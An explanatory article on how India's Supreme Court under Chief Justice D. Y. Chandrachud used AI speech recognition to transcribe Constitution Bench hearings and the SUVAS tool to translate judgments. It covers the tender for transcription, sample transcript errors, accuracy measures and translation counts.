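# AI transcription and translation in India's Supreme Court under Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud

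## The Court, its language and its records before the AI tools

The Supreme Court of India, in New Delhi, is the country's highest court of appeal and the final interpreter of its Constitution. While Dhananjaya Yeshwant Chandrachud was Chief Justice, from November 2022 to November 2024, the Court used artificial intelligence in two projects to address long-standing problems. From 21 February 2023, it used speech recognition to transcribe some hearings live. It also greatly expanded its use of SUVAS, software it had launched in 2019 to translate judgments from English into other Indian languages.

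The Chief Justice presides over the Court, decides which judges hear which cases and heads the administration. Because judges retire at 65, even two years is a long term by recent standards. Chandrachud, whose father had been the sixteenth Chief Justice, took the oath as the fiftieth on 9 November 2022 (SCC Online, *50th Chief Justice of India Dr D.Y. Chandrachud Retires*, 2024). He left on 10 November 2024, the day before his sixty-fifth birthday. Before becoming Chief Justice, he had practised law in Bombay and served as a law officer of the central government from 1998, a judge of the Bombay High Court from 2000, Chief Justice of the Allahabad High Court from 2013 and a judge of the Supreme Court from May 2016 (Supreme Court Observer, *D.Y. Chandrachud*).

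By July 2020, more than two years before he became Chief Justice, Chandrachud was also chairing the Supreme Court's e-Committee, which dates from 2004 and directs the computerisation of courts across India. That June the committee had asked experts from three outside organisations to plan the next phase. Their draft, which the committee put out for comment in April 2021, already included transcripts of hearings among its goals, as the news agency PTI reported in Udayavani's *SC's e-committee releases draft proposal for phase III of e-Courts project* (2021). The e-Committee's finished plan, the *Digital Courts Vision & Roadmap* (2022), promised lawyers and litigants a typed transcript "immediately with the order". The plan said people could use transcripts to prepare appeals, understand a decision, search for a passage, or show a litigant who had not been in court what happened there. Transcripts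 would also make hearings accessible to people with disabilities.

The Court first tried live transcription on its Constitution Benches. Most Supreme Court cases go before two or three judges. Article 145(3) of the Constitution requires at least five for a case that raises "a substantial question of law" about the Constitution's interpretation, and lawyers call such a bench a Constitution Bench. Because the question must be substantial, many cases that touch on the Constitution don't need five judges, as Pai (2017) points out in *Reference To A Constitution Bench*. Some Constitution Benches have more than five. In Chandrachud's term, five judges struck down a scheme for anonymous donations to political parties, seven ended the immunity of legislators who take bribes for their votes, and nine considered when private property counts as a resource of the community.

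### A court that works in English

Article 348(1) of the Constitution requires all proceedings in the Supreme Court and in the High Courts, the top courts of the states, to be in English "until Parliament by law otherwise provides" (Indian Kanoon, *Article 348(1) in Constitution of India*).

A state's Governor, with the President's consent, can make an exception to the rule by authorising Hindi or the state's own official language in its High Court. Governors authorised Hindi in the High Courts of Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar between 1950 and 1972. Five more states later asked for Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Bengali and Kannada in their High Courts. The government has sought the Chief Justice's consent to such requests since 1965, and in October 2012 the judges of the Supreme Court, meeting together, rejected all five. Tamil Nadu asked again, and in January 2016 the Chief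 Justice conveyed a second refusal, which was unanimous. The Ministry of Law and Justice set out this history for Parliament in *Use of Regional Languages in Courts* (2024).

The Governor's power does not extend to the Supreme Court. A bench led by Chandrachud dismissed a petition that challenged Article 348(1) and asked for proceedings in Hindi, as Verdictum reported in *Supreme Court Dismisses Petition Challenging Article 348*. Because hearings and judgments had to be in English, the Court could reach people who do not read English only by translating afterwards.

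In the 2011 census, only about one Indian in ten listed English among the languages they spoke. The government's Press Information Bureau, in *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), describes language as a long-standing structural barrier in the justice system, with judgments mostly in English and many litigants working in regional languages. Someone who lost a case in the Supreme Court often had to rely on a lawyer to learn why. As a modest remedy, the e-Committee's 2022 plan suggested that help desks might eventually post litigants copies of judgments in their own languages.

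### Arguments without a transcript

Article 129 of the Constitution makes the Supreme Court a "court of record", whose acts and proceedings are "enrolled for perpetual memory and testimony", in Justice A. M. Khanwilkar's words in *Swapnil Tripathi versus Supreme Court of India* (2018). There was no such record of what lawyers and judges said to each other in a hearing. Courts relied on handwritten notes, selective dictation and later summaries. Stenographers in Indian courts have traditionally taken down only what somebody tells them to, according to DAKSH, a Bengaluru research group that studies the courts and one of the three organisations behind the 2022 plan.

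The judgment was the main official record of what had been argued, and the judge who wrote it chose which arguments to mention. G. Mohan Gopal, a legal academic who sometimes appears before the Court, gave Scroll.in an example from his own practice. In the challenge to the job and education quotas for "economically weaker sections", he had argued that the policy was unconstitutional because only people from "forward" classes could benefit. U. U. Lalit, then Chief Justice, acknowledged from the bench that this was one of the most important issues in the case, but none of the judgments dealt with it.

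The 2018 decision came after Indira Jaising, a senior advocate, and several other petitioners asked the Court to stream important hearings live. The Attorney General, K. K. Venugopal, submitted guidelines suggesting that the Court might also provide transcribing facilities "in the future", and the Court said it generally agreed with the guidelines. Chandrachud, one of the three judges, wrote in a separate opinion, published with Khanwilkar's, that access to justice is incomplete unless litigants can "see, hear and understand" the proceedings first hand. In his survey of foreign practice, he noted that the High Court of Australia publishes transcripts within a day or two of most hearings.

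Four years passed before the Supreme Court streamed any proceedings. High Courts began streaming earlier, during the pandemic, starting with Gujarat's in October 2020. In September 2022 Jaising wrote to the judges again, asking for permanent records of the arguments as well as live video, according to Madhyamam's *Indira Jaising urges Supreme Court to live stream proceedings*. The judges agreed unanimously to start with Constitution Benches. The first streams, from three such benches on 27 September 2022, drew about 800,000 views, as Vats reported in *India dispatch* (2022).

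Streaming let anyone watch a hearing without travelling to Delhi. It did much less to help people find or quote a particular exchange, since a hearing can run for days and viewers cannot search video as they would text. Vats also raised the worry that short clips taken out of context would feed misinformation.

On 25 November 2022, barely two weeks into Chandrachud's term, Jaising again urged his bench to keep a permanent record of proceedings. He replied that this would be very expensive and might take an army of people, according to The Leaflet's *CJI bench directs Supreme Court to consider Indira Jaising's plea*. This is a little surprising, since his committee had just made transcripts a priority, but he was objecting to the labour and not to the idea. The order in the Supreme Court of India's *Indira Jaising versus Secretary General & Ors* (2023) lists an "audio transcript" among her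 suggestions of 16 January 2023, as a more affordable option than regular transcripts. She probably meant an archive of sound recordings, because LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Agrees To Consider Suggestions Made By Senior Advocate Indira Jaising* reports that her example in court was the American practice of recording hearings and keeping the audio. Five weeks later a screen in Chandrachud's courtroom was showing text, and Bar and Bench traced the idea back to her plea.

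The lawyers and journalists who spoke to Scroll.in within days of the first trial of transcription mostly welcomed it. Sanjoy Ghose, a senior advocate, expected lawyers to cut unnecessary submissions once they knew that every word would stay on file, and thought transcripts could settle later disputes over whether somebody had argued a point. Jaising expected lawyers to talk over one another less. Manu Sebastian, the managing editor of the legal news site LiveLaw, wanted to check reports against a text without watching the video. But Ghose also thought that government lawyers, who sometimes quietly concede hopeless cases, would stop doing so if their concessions went into a transcript.

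### How speech recognition and machine translation work

In automatic speech recognition, a microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second. Software cuts the stream into overlapping slices of about a fortieth of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. Those measurements go into a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable values. Engineers train the network by running it on many hours of recorded speech for which they already have correct transcripts. An algorithm adjusts the values a little each time the output is wrong.

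Given new speech, the trained network produces probabilities for possible pieces of text, and a search procedure looks for the likeliest sequence. If X is the sound and W a candidate text, the target is

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid X)$$

that is, the text with the highest probability given the sound. Where the sound is unclear, wording that was common in the training material tends to win. The result usually reads smoothly even where it is wrong, which makes mistakes hard to spot without going back to the recording.

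Courtroom speech is difficult to transcribe automatically. Lawyers in the Supreme Court come from all over India and speak English with the sounds of many first languages, so a network trained mainly on American or British voices will transcribe some of their words incorrectly. When two people talk at once, their voices arrive as one mixed signal, and Chandrachud warned counsel about this on the first day of the transcription trial. Case names and legal Latin such as *res judicata* are rare, so the software may replace them with more common words that sound similar. More suitable training material helps. The Press Information Bureau describes the Court's system as trained on legal vocabulary, accents and courtroom dialogue, with people doing the final validation.

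Machine translation uses a similar kind of network on written text. Its training material is pairs of sentences, an English one and a human translation of it. The software splits a new English sentence into fragments and builds the Hindi or Tamil sentence one fragment at a time. With X now the English sentence and Y the translation, the probability of the whole is a product of small steps:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

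Each new fragment of the translation depends on the English text and on everything the software has already written. The software cannot try every possible translation, so it searches for a highly probable one.

Translation software works from a finished judgment, so it doesn't have to deal with accents or cross-talk. Legal terms are a bigger difficulty. In a court a "suit" is a case and a "prayer" is what a party asks the judge to order, but these words usually mean something else in everyday text, and a network trained mostly on everyday text tends to choose the everyday meaning. The software may also translate names that it should only respell in the new script, turning a firm called Sunrise Traders, for example, into the Hindi words for dawn and merchants. Judgments also contain very long sentences, and Hindi normally puts the verb at the end of its clause, so the software has to move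 words a long way and still attach each "not" to the right verb. There is also far more translated text for training in Hindi than in a smaller language such as Khasi.

### Counting errors

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. Somebody listens to the recording and types out exactly what the speaker said, and a program then lines up the software's text against that reference. It counts the words the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

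$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In this invented example, a lawyer says a sentence of 20 words: "My Lords, the High Court could not have quashed the notification without hearing the State on the question of delay." The two machine transcripts that follow are also invented.

| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lord, the High Court could not have quashed notification without hearing the State on the question of the delay. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/20 = 15% | Unchanged |
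| My Lords, the High Court could have quashed the notification without hearing the State on the question of delay. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Reversed |

The first transcript has three small errors, none of which would mislead a reader. The second omits only the word "not", which reverses the lawyer's argument, yet it scores three times better because the formula gives every word the same weight. A proofreader working without the audio would have no reason to question the second transcript, because it is still good English.

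Small error rates also add up over a day's hearing. Four and a half hours of argument at 130 words a minute comes to about 35,000 words, so an error rate of 5% would leave some 1,750 mistakes in the transcript. Most would be harmless, but finding the others takes someone who has the recording or remembers what they said. The software therefore removes much of the typing that Chandrachud had worried about in November 2022, but people still have a good deal of checking to do.

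Word error rate does not work well for translation. There is only one correct record of what a lawyer said, but two competent translators will produce different Hindi sentences from the same English one, so counting the differences would penalise good wording. Automatic scores for translation exist, but they also compare the output with a human version. Somebody who reads both languages and knows the law has to compare a translated judgment with the original to tell whether it still means what the judge wrote.

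## Live transcription of Constitution Bench hearings

### The first day

The Court began live transcription with a widely followed case over the political dispute in Maharashtra. The state's government had fallen in June 2022 after Eknath Shinde led a revolt within the ruling Shiv Sena party against the Chief Minister, Uddhav Thackeray. Five judges led by Chandrachud were hearing the dispute that followed. At 10:30 a.m. on 21 February 2023, a screen in Court Room 1, the Chief Justice's courtroom, began showing the arguments as text. The screen faced the lawyers, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court hearings to be transcribed live*, and The Hindu (2023) reported that the text also appeared on the live stream.

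The text came from TERES, a service of the Bengaluru company Nomology Technology. It usually served law firms and people working in arbitration, the private hearings where companies often settle commercial disputes. Vikas Mahendra, an arbitration lawyer who had worked in Singapore, set it up in 2018 with his brother, an engineer, and his brother-in-law. According to Mohan (2023), in *India's Supreme Court tests using AI to transcribe hearings*, Mahendra caught Chandrachud between speeches at an arbitration conference in Delhi and showed him the live transcription TERES was doing there. This was probably the Delhi Arbitration Weekend, where Firstpost's *AI to transcribe Supreme Court hearings in India* places TERES shortly before the launch. Within two days Chandrachud's office had asked for a trial. The Court did not invite competing bids until May.

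Chandrachud told the lawyers that, at least in Constitution Bench cases, there would now be "a permanent record of the arguments". He thought it would help law colleges as well as counsel, since students could study how lawyers had argued a case. He expected the trial to last "a day or two, to iron out creases", before live transcription became the norm, according to Business Standard's *In a first, top court to use AI for live transcription*. In December the government was still calling it a trial.

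Justice P. S. Narasimha, also on the bench, said, "We will become truly a court of record, because every word is recorded." He was using the phrase more literally than it is used in Article 129 of the Constitution, under which the Court had been a court of record since 1950 without transcripts.

Lawyers had to speak one at a time for every word to be recorded. Justice M. R. Shah asked them to "argue one by one", and Chandrachud agreed that two voices at once would be a problem. Narasimha passed on a suggestion that anyone who wanted to interrupt should signal to the bench first. Indira Jaising told Scroll.in that the lawyers complied that day.

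The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, then mentioned that some trial courts in Gujarat had systems that could pick up lawyers' "internal whisperings". Kapil Sibal, a senior advocate who had just welcomed the transcripts, called this "very dangerous". His concern was reasonable, because lawyers whisper confidential advice to clients and colleagues during hearings, and speech recognition will transcribe whatever the microphone picks up.

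### From the microphone to the website

During a hearing, TERES's software turned the speech into draft text, which appeared on the screen in Court Room 1. The company had been training the software on earlier pleadings, the written cases that parties file, to make it better at names, places and legal terms. A team of transcribers corrected the draft as they watched the live video. The Court published the corrected transcript on its website five to six hours later, according to Mohan, and the first transcript was up by the end of the first day.

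The lawyers' role is less clear. Chandrachud said in court that counsel would get a link during the day and "could also look at it", while staff corrected the errors by evening. Business Standard and the news site Supreme Court Observer both say lawyers proofread the transcripts before publication. Mohan mentions only the company's transcribers. Perhaps every lawyer got the link but only some used it, since a senior advocate who had been arguing all day would have had little time to proofread 35,000 words by evening.

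It makes sense to involve the lawyers because they know what they argued and are most likely to notice a missing "not". But they also have an interest in how they come across, and might be tempted to improve an answer that went badly. None of these accounts explains who decided when opposing counsel remembered an exchange differently, or whether the judges checked their own remarks.

TERES's editing is only partly documented. Mahendra called "a manual layer of correction" crucial, and said live digital transcription costs a fifth as much as human transcription and takes a fifth as long. He did not tell Mohan how many transcribers worked on a hearing, whether they replayed doubtful passages or how much of the draft they usually changed. The last figure would be especially useful because it would give a rough error rate for the software, and TERES could easily calculate it by comparing its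 drafts with the corrected versions.

### Nine transcripts for 25 hearings

By 18 May 2023, the Court had published transcripts of nine (36%) of the 25 Constitution Bench hearings it had held since the launch, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC's Live Transcription Project: A Failed Experiment?* (2023).

The Maharashtra case had transcripts for the first three of its nine days. The same-sex marriage hearings had the best coverage, with six transcripts for ten days. There were no transcripts for the single hearing on WhatsApp's privacy policy or the five days on the "group of companies" doctrine, under which an arbitration agreement can sometimes bind a company that didn't sign it because another company in its group did.

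The Court published transcripts irregularly. It posted them for three of the four hearings in February and none of the eight in March. In April it posted the transcript for each of the first three days of the marriage case the day after the hearing. The transcript for day 7 followed on 6 May, and those for days 9 and 10 on 15 May.

Supreme Court Observer speculated that proofreading might have been slow, or that unclear and overlapping speech might have made some hearings hard to transcribe. Cross-talk seems the weaker explanation, because it would spoil only parts of a transcript, and the lawyers presumably did not talk over each other much more in March than in February. A shortage of people to correct the drafts would better explain a month without transcripts, though this is also a guess. The WhatsApp hearing may have a different explanation, because Justice K. M. Joseph led that bench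 and the transcription trial had started in the Chief Justice's courtroom.

A year after the launch, publication was much steadier. The Supreme Court of India's *Latest Updates* page lists 16 transcripts of hearings held between 30 January and 15 March 2024, and gives upload dates for 14. Nine went up the day after the hearing, three after two days and two after five. Half of the 16 are from a single case, in which nine judges considered whether states can tax mining. The page includes only hearings that got a transcript, so it cannot be used to update the 36% figure.

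The government's count also doesn't show how many hearing days were transcribed. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Proceedings of Supreme Court* (2023), the minister's answer to Parliament on 8 December 2023, reported transcripts in "almost 10 (main)" Constitution Bench matters. A main matter is the lead case in a group and can take one day or ten, so the count might well include a case with three transcripts for nine days of hearings.

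### The tender

On 23 May 2023, the Court invited bids for the work. Its tender, *Design, Development, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Solution* (Supreme Court of India, 2023), gave the winner 60 days to deliver a working system and required four years of support. The system would start with Constitution Benches and could later extend to all cases. On 19 June, the Registry, the Court's administrative office, answered bidders' questions in a notice (Supreme Court of India, 2023), and some of the answers changed the terms.

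| Requirement | Tender, 23 May 2023 | Answers to bidders, 19 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No figure in the scope of work | Error rate "<5% at best" |
| Speed | Text on courtroom monitors "almost on real-time basis" | Delay under 100 milliseconds |
| Speaker labels | Summaries by speaker or party | Identification of all speakers from the live feed |
| File formats | Searchable PDF/A (for archives), HTML and word-processor files, with time stamps | Subtitles to go with the video |
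| Ownership and data | Source code to the Court; no sharing of data or transcripts with third parties | Source code stays with the supplier; the Court keeps its rights in the recordings |
| Human correction | Transcribers proofread, then reviewers, before the Registry gets the text | Supplier to manage without depending on the Registry |

The accuracy target is loosely worded. The Registry presumably meant 5% as a ceiling, but "at best" normally describes the most favourable case. It is also unclear from the answer whether the figure is a word error rate, and whether it applies to the raw text on the screen or the proofread version. A 5% error rate would be respectable for raw text from a courtroom with many accents, but poor for a transcript that two sets of people had corrected.

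The revised scoring also gave no separate marks for accuracy. It gave 45% of the technical marks to the bidder's approach and work plan, 20% to features such as bookmarks and summaries, 15% each to experience and a demonstration, and 5% for being a legally registered organisation. The Registry could disqualify a bidder after the demonstration, so a company might still have lost the contract if its output was very poor. The Registry offered all bidders recordings of five cases but declined to supply training data covering different accents and speaking styles.

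The speed requirement looks unrealistic. At 130 words a minute, each word takes nearly half a second to say, and recognition software often needs the next few words to identify the last one. The supplier would also have to work from the live-stream feed, which may add further delay. A lag of a second or two would hardly matter to lawyers following the text on a monitor.

The changes to checking and ownership are more important. During the transcription trial, the lawyers who had argued a case at least had a chance to correct the transcript before publication. Under the tender, the supplier's transcribers and reviewers would do all the proofreading before the Court emailed the transcript to the lawyers. This would probably be faster, but it would exclude the lawyers from proofreading, and they are best placed to catch errors that still read as good English.

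The tender had also reserved the Court's right to have a different company maintain the system later. That would be harder because the original supplier kept the source code. The Court seems to have seen the problem, because in November 2023 it issued a notice about an undertaking for an "exit management plan".

Fourteen companies submitted valid bids, and the Supreme Court of India (2023) called them to demonstrate their systems on 13 and 15 September. On 13 January 2024, the Supreme Court of India (2024) named five of them as technically qualified: TCG Digital Solutions, Nomology Technology (with TERES), Webnyay, Jupitice Justice Technologies and Tagbin Services. The Court scheduled the opening of their price bids for 17 January, almost five months later than first planned.

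It is not clear who won the tender. The notices about it on the Supreme Court of India's *Tenders* page end with the opening of the price bids. Bar and Bench's company news item *TERES establishes a global presence with Singapore launch* describes TERES as an approved provider of the Court, and an opinion article in ThePrint names it as the transcriber of Constitution Bench hearings. TERES may have won the contract, or the Court may simply have kept the trial going.

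### Errors in a published transcript

On 13 December 2023 five judges reconsidered an earlier ruling, *Asian Resurfacing*, under which a "stay" (a court order pausing a trial) was automatically "vacated" (cancelled) after six months. The Supreme Court of India's *Transcript of Hearing* (2023) for that day has 26 pages, with numbered lines and a name before each speaker's words. The cover labels it version 1.0, lists the Supreme Court as its owner and gives the day of the hearing as its release date.

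Each page has the line "Transcribed by TERES", but the document does not mention AI. It has no disclaimer or statement of whether the text or the video prevails if they differ. Its only timestamp is 11:05 am, at the start, so a reader has to search the recording to check a passage.

The transcript is mostly easy to follow. In nine places it has the word "UNCLEAR" in brackets, which is better than a guess. It also contains several definite mistakes:

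- A lawyer says that people serve papers in advance on the "State Council", which then has a chance to be heard. He means the state's counsel, its lawyer. The two words sound the same, and the transcript has "Government Counsel" correctly two pages later.
- A lawyer reads aloud from a judgment about how far courts may make law, and the text refers to the power available to "constitutional Gods". The judgment was about constitutional courts.
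- The High Courts' power of superintendence over lower courts, under Article 227, becomes "Superintendent's jurisdiction".
- One sentence begins "Som 226", where the speaker is discussing Article 226 and "Som" is not a word.
- A lawyer reads out an old provision that no interim order "shall" be made "unless" the applicant had supplied copies of the papers. The transcript has "No, interim order shall", and the comma turns a prohibition into something like its opposite until the reader reaches "unless".

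The comma would not count towards a word error rate, because the usual calculation ignores punctuation.

Other passages look wrong but could only be confirmed by checking the recording. Rakesh Dwivedi, who opened the argument, says "automatic reservation" is no solution during a discussion of automatic vacation. "Reservation" is the Indian term for job and education quotas, which had nothing to do with the case, but he may have misspoken. *Asian Resurfacing* appears once as "Asia Resurfacing". In a quick exchange about Article 226(3), two consecutive entries are under Dwivedi's name. The second may belong to somebody else, or the transcriber may just have started a new line.

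A careful reader would still understand what the lawyers wanted despite these errors, but someone searching the text for "State Counsel" would miss the passage about serving papers. These are also only the errors visible in the transcript itself. Finding others, such as a dropped "not", would require comparing the transcript with the video. Checking even a few pages from each of a dozen hearings would give a useful estimate of the error rate. The Court has set an accuracy target but has not published a measured error rate. The government's accounts of the system to Parliament in 2023 and 2025 and the Press Information Bureau's 2026 account do not include one either.

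### Regular hearing days

In March 2025, four months after Chandrachud retired, the minister told Parliament that the "competent authority" had directed the Court to consider transcribing arguments on "regular hearing days i.e. Thursdays" (Ministry of Law and Justice, *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management*, 2025). At regular hearings, the Court hears full argument in cases it has already admitted. By February 2026, the Press Information Bureau was describing the system as "being gradually extended" to these days, but it did not say how many courtrooms or transcripts were involved.

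Proofreading would be the hard part of extending live transcription to every courtroom. The Registry told bidders in 2023 that the Court had 17 courtrooms, not counting two used by its registrars. If argument ran for a full day in all 17, at about 35,000 words each, the proofreaders would have almost 600,000 words to check.

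## Translation of judgments with SUVAS

The translation project involved far more text than the transcripts did. In January 2023, e-SCR, the Court's free online portal for judgments published in its official law reports, held 34,015 judgments, most only in English. SUVAS could draft a translation quickly, but a person then had to check it.

### From hand translation to SUVAS

The Court set up its Translation Cell in December 2010. At first the Cell mainly translated Hindi police reports, witness statements and trial court judgments into English for the judges, according to the *Supreme Court Chronicle* (2024), the Court's newsletter. In 2019 it also began translating the Court's own judgments from English into Hindi, and that July the Court started posting judgments in several regional languages. Translators still did all of this work by hand.

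In July 2019, the Ministry of Law and Justice (2019) told Parliament that AI translation was "at the initial stage". The Court launched SUVAS on 26 November 2019, under Chief Justice Sharad Arvind Bobde. Bar and Bench's *Constitution Day celebrations* quotes the Court's announcement, which described a "machine assisted" tool for translating legal documents between English and nine Indian languages.

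Bobde was more interested in what SUVAS could do for people with pending cases. In a speech that ThePrint published, he said that translating judgments was useful but "pales in comparison" with helping litigants and lawyers whom language had kept from timely justice. He was presumably thinking of case papers. Registry officials explained in ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages* that criminal appeals by poor defendants were delayed because nobody had translated the police papers into English.

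Sources differ on which nine languages SUVAS covers. The law minister's list, in the Rajya Sabha's *Mobile application to read Supreme Court Judgments* (2019), a record of questions in Parliament's upper house, includes Assamese, Odia and Urdu. ThePrint's list has Punjabi, Gujarati and Malayalam instead. The minister probably confused two lists, because his nine languages are exactly those in which the Court was already posting judgments. A later law minister's list, in LatestLaws' *Law Minister speaks about the functioning of SUVAS application*, matches ThePrint's with Urdu added.

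The Court began by translating judgments in 14 kinds of case, including labour, land acquisition, family and criminal matters. A member of the Rajya Sabha objected that the list left out public interest litigation, where the Court rules on matters that affect large numbers of people. Supreme Court Observer's *What Types of Judgments is the SC Translating* found that most of the judgments translated between March 2020 and December 2021 were about public employment or ordinary civil disputes.

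The engine behind SUVAS came from outside the Court, although ThePrint described the software as "developed in-house". The technology company Tarento built the engine with the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the software billionaire Nandan Nilekani. They called it Anuvaad, the Hindi for "translation", and released the code for anyone to use. The Supreme Court of Bangladesh runs its own copy. Anuvaad can read both scanned and digital judgments, and AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says users can plug in different translation models and maintain a glossary of fixed terms. Tarento claims in *Anuvaad* that the engine translates legal text better than Google Translate and general sentences about as well. This is plausible, since Tarento trained its models on pairs of legal sentences, but the company gives no scores.

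### The 90% target

The Registry's early target for SUVAS was "at least 90 per cent accuracy". An official told ThePrint that people would handle "the remaining 10 per cent", but did not explain what the percentage measured.

In a judgment of 10,000 words and 400 sentences, 90% accuracy by word would leave 1,000 wrong words, which could be spread over nearly every sentence, while 90% accuracy by sentence would leave only 40 sentences to correct. The accuracy figure could also have been an average mark from reviewers, which wouldn't correspond to any particular number of mistakes. Like the word error rate, none of these measures would show how serious the mistakes were.

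The official's division of labour also has a practical problem. The software cannot identify which 10% is wrong, so a person has to read the whole draft against the English to find it.

The Court does not seem to have published a result for this target. The Press Information Bureau's 2026 account of SUVAS has no accuracy figure.

### From the English text to e-SCR

SUVAS translates a judgment from English into a draft in another language. A person then vets the draft against the original. The finished translation goes to the Translation Cell, which uploads it to e-SCR.

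In 2024 the Cell's five senior and six junior translators vetted the Hindi translations of recent judgments. For older judgments, the Court had enlisted the High Courts of Hindi-speaking states and practising lawyers. The High Courts also vetted translations into the other regional languages, and a registrar at the Supreme Court coordinated the work.

An email from the Delhi High Court shows that the translation effort was hurried. On 12 September 2023 the Supreme Court's Secretary General, its most senior official, told the High Courts that Chandrachud wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi before Constitution Day, 26 November. The Secretary General asked them to form panels of retired and serving judicial officers (the judges of the lower courts), trainees at judicial academies, retired translators and district court advocates. The next day, *Seeking willingness from Judicial Officers and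 Advocates* (Dudeja, 2023) gave Delhi's district judges until 4 p.m. on 16 September to find volunteers. Advocates were preferably to have three years' experience.

The Court had allowed 75 days. Even if a quarter of the judgments already existed in Hindi, the panels would have had to vet 360 a day, including weekends. They missed the deadline, but the Court still launched a Hindi version of e-SCR on Constitution Day. The Supreme Court of India's *Supreme Court Chronicle* (2023) reports 21,867 judgments in Hindi as of 6 December, about 60% of the target.

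Vetters earned 100 rupees, a little over a dollar, for each page of the English original. A vetter who spent ten minutes on a page would make 600 rupees an hour, and one who spent 20 minutes would make 300. The flat rate therefore rewards quick reading, although a retired judge might well have read carefully regardless. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the minister's answer to Parliament that December, lists retired judicial officers, translators and advocates as recipients of the fee and states that the Court got no separate funds for the project.

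Chandrachud gave a more reassuring account, quoted in LiveLaw's *District judiciary predominantly a regional language judiciary*: "We have retired district judges who look at these translations." Retired judges are a good choice because they know both the law and the language of their local courts. But the workforce also included trainees, who would be less likely to spot a subtle legal error.

Judges also sat on committees that supervised the work. According to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Promotion of Hindi in Higher Courts* (2024), Chandrachud set up the AI Assisted Legal Translation Advisory Committee under Justice Abhay S. Oka, and each High Court had a similar committee. The committees met regularly to speed up the translations. The Press Information Bureau also credits them with overseeing "quality and constitutional accuracy", but they could not have read tens of thousands of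 translations. The official accounts do not mention a second reader for each text, so the vetter's approval was probably the last real check in most cases.

### Which text counts

At first the Registry did not want to publish translations with a disclaimer. "We want it to be authentic before it is made public," the official told ThePrint. Courts have since become more cautious. The Calcutta High Court attaches a disclaimer to translations of its own judgments, stating that the translation is only for the litigant's understanding and that the English version "shall be authentic" for all practical and official purposes. Translations of Supreme Court judgments have no greater authority, even without a disclaimer, because Article 348(1) makes English the language of the Court's proceedings.

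Only the English version of a judgment has legal force, which limits the legal damage from a bad translation because nobody can enforce a mistake in the Hindi text. This is less help to the people the project is for, since someone who cannot read English cannot check the English version. Restricting translations to the litigant's own use would also be hard to reconcile with Chandrachud's aim of getting the judgments into district courts, where lawyers might want to cite them.

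### Counting judgments and counting translations

Official figures usually describe "judgments translated", but the totals add up translations. A judgment that exists in Hindi, Tamil and Punjabi counts three times.

Supreme Court Observer's *SC Releases 1,268 Translated Judgments on Republic Day 2023* (2023) divided 2,283 translations by 34,015 judgments to get 6.71%. But 177 of those translations were in languages other than Hindi, and some of the same judgments were probably counted more than once because they also had Hindi versions. The share of judgments with any translation was between 6.2% and 6.7%.

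The August 2024 figures in the table come from an official statement reproduced in India Education Diary's *Supreme Court Adopts AI for Translation and Legal Research*.

| Date | Hindi | Other languages | All translations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2,106 | 177 | 2,283 | Supreme Court Observer |
| 2 December 2023 | 21,908 | 9,276 | 31,184 | Ministry of Law and Justice |
| April 2024 | 36,250 | 11,945 | 48,195 | Supreme Court of India |
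| 5 August 2024 | 36,271 | 17,142 | 53,413 | India Education Diary |
| 6 December 2024 | 36,324 | 42,765 | 79,089 | Ministry of Law and Justice |

The Hindi column comes closest to a count of judgments, since each judgment should appear in it only once. Its total grew seventeenfold in about 15 months, by which time nearly every reported judgment seems to have had a Hindi version. Only 74 more were added in the next eight months, to December 2024, even though the Translation Cell was supposed to translate new judgments regularly. The Court numbers its judgments through the year, and it had reached number 228 by 11 March 2024. Not all judgments go into the official reports, but so few translations still suggest that a new backlog was forming, unless the government's Hindi figures were out of date.

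Translations into the other languages increased fastest between August and December 2024, by more than 25,000. Chandrachud retired on 10 November, so some of this increase may have come after his term.

In the Court's white paper on AI, Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) wrote that SUVAS had enabled the translation of about 36,000 judgments into 19 languages "in 2023 alone". This does not fit the official counts. There were about 22,000 judgments in Hindi at the start of December 2023, and the total reached 36,000 only in the following months. If all 36,000 judgments had been translated into 19 languages, there would have been 684,000 translations, almost nine times the number a year later. Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues probably combined the Hindi total with the list of available languages. The number of languages is also uncertain, since the Ministry of Law and Justice named 18 in March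 2025.

In December 2023, the minister attributed all 31,184 translations to AI tools, but the total probably includes some of the judgments that people had translated by hand since 2019.

The most recent breakdown by language is also from December 2023. Hindi accounted for 70% of the translations, and Punjabi, Kannada, Tamil and Gujarati for most of the rest. There were 39 translations in Bengali, six in Urdu, five in Assamese and one each in Garo, Khasi and Konkani.

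Much of the difference between languages probably depended on how many vetters each High Court could find and how hard its committee pushed. The number of speakers explains little of it. About 97 million people gave Bengali as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, almost three times as many as Punjabi, which had 3,574 translations. Official priorities don't explain it either, since Odia had only 104 translations even though Chandrachud had announced that the Court would start with Hindi, Tamil, Gujarati and Odia. By March 2025 the list of languages also included Kashmiri and Santali. Chandrachud recalled that President Droupadi Murmu had suggested Santali to him, especially for judgments on tribal rights.

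### "Leave granted"

Someone who wants to appeal to the Supreme Court often has to ask its permission first, in a special leave petition. The Court can reject the petition without giving reasons. "Leave granted" means the Court has admitted the case as a full appeal and will have to give a reasoned judgment. Many of its judgments begin with these words.

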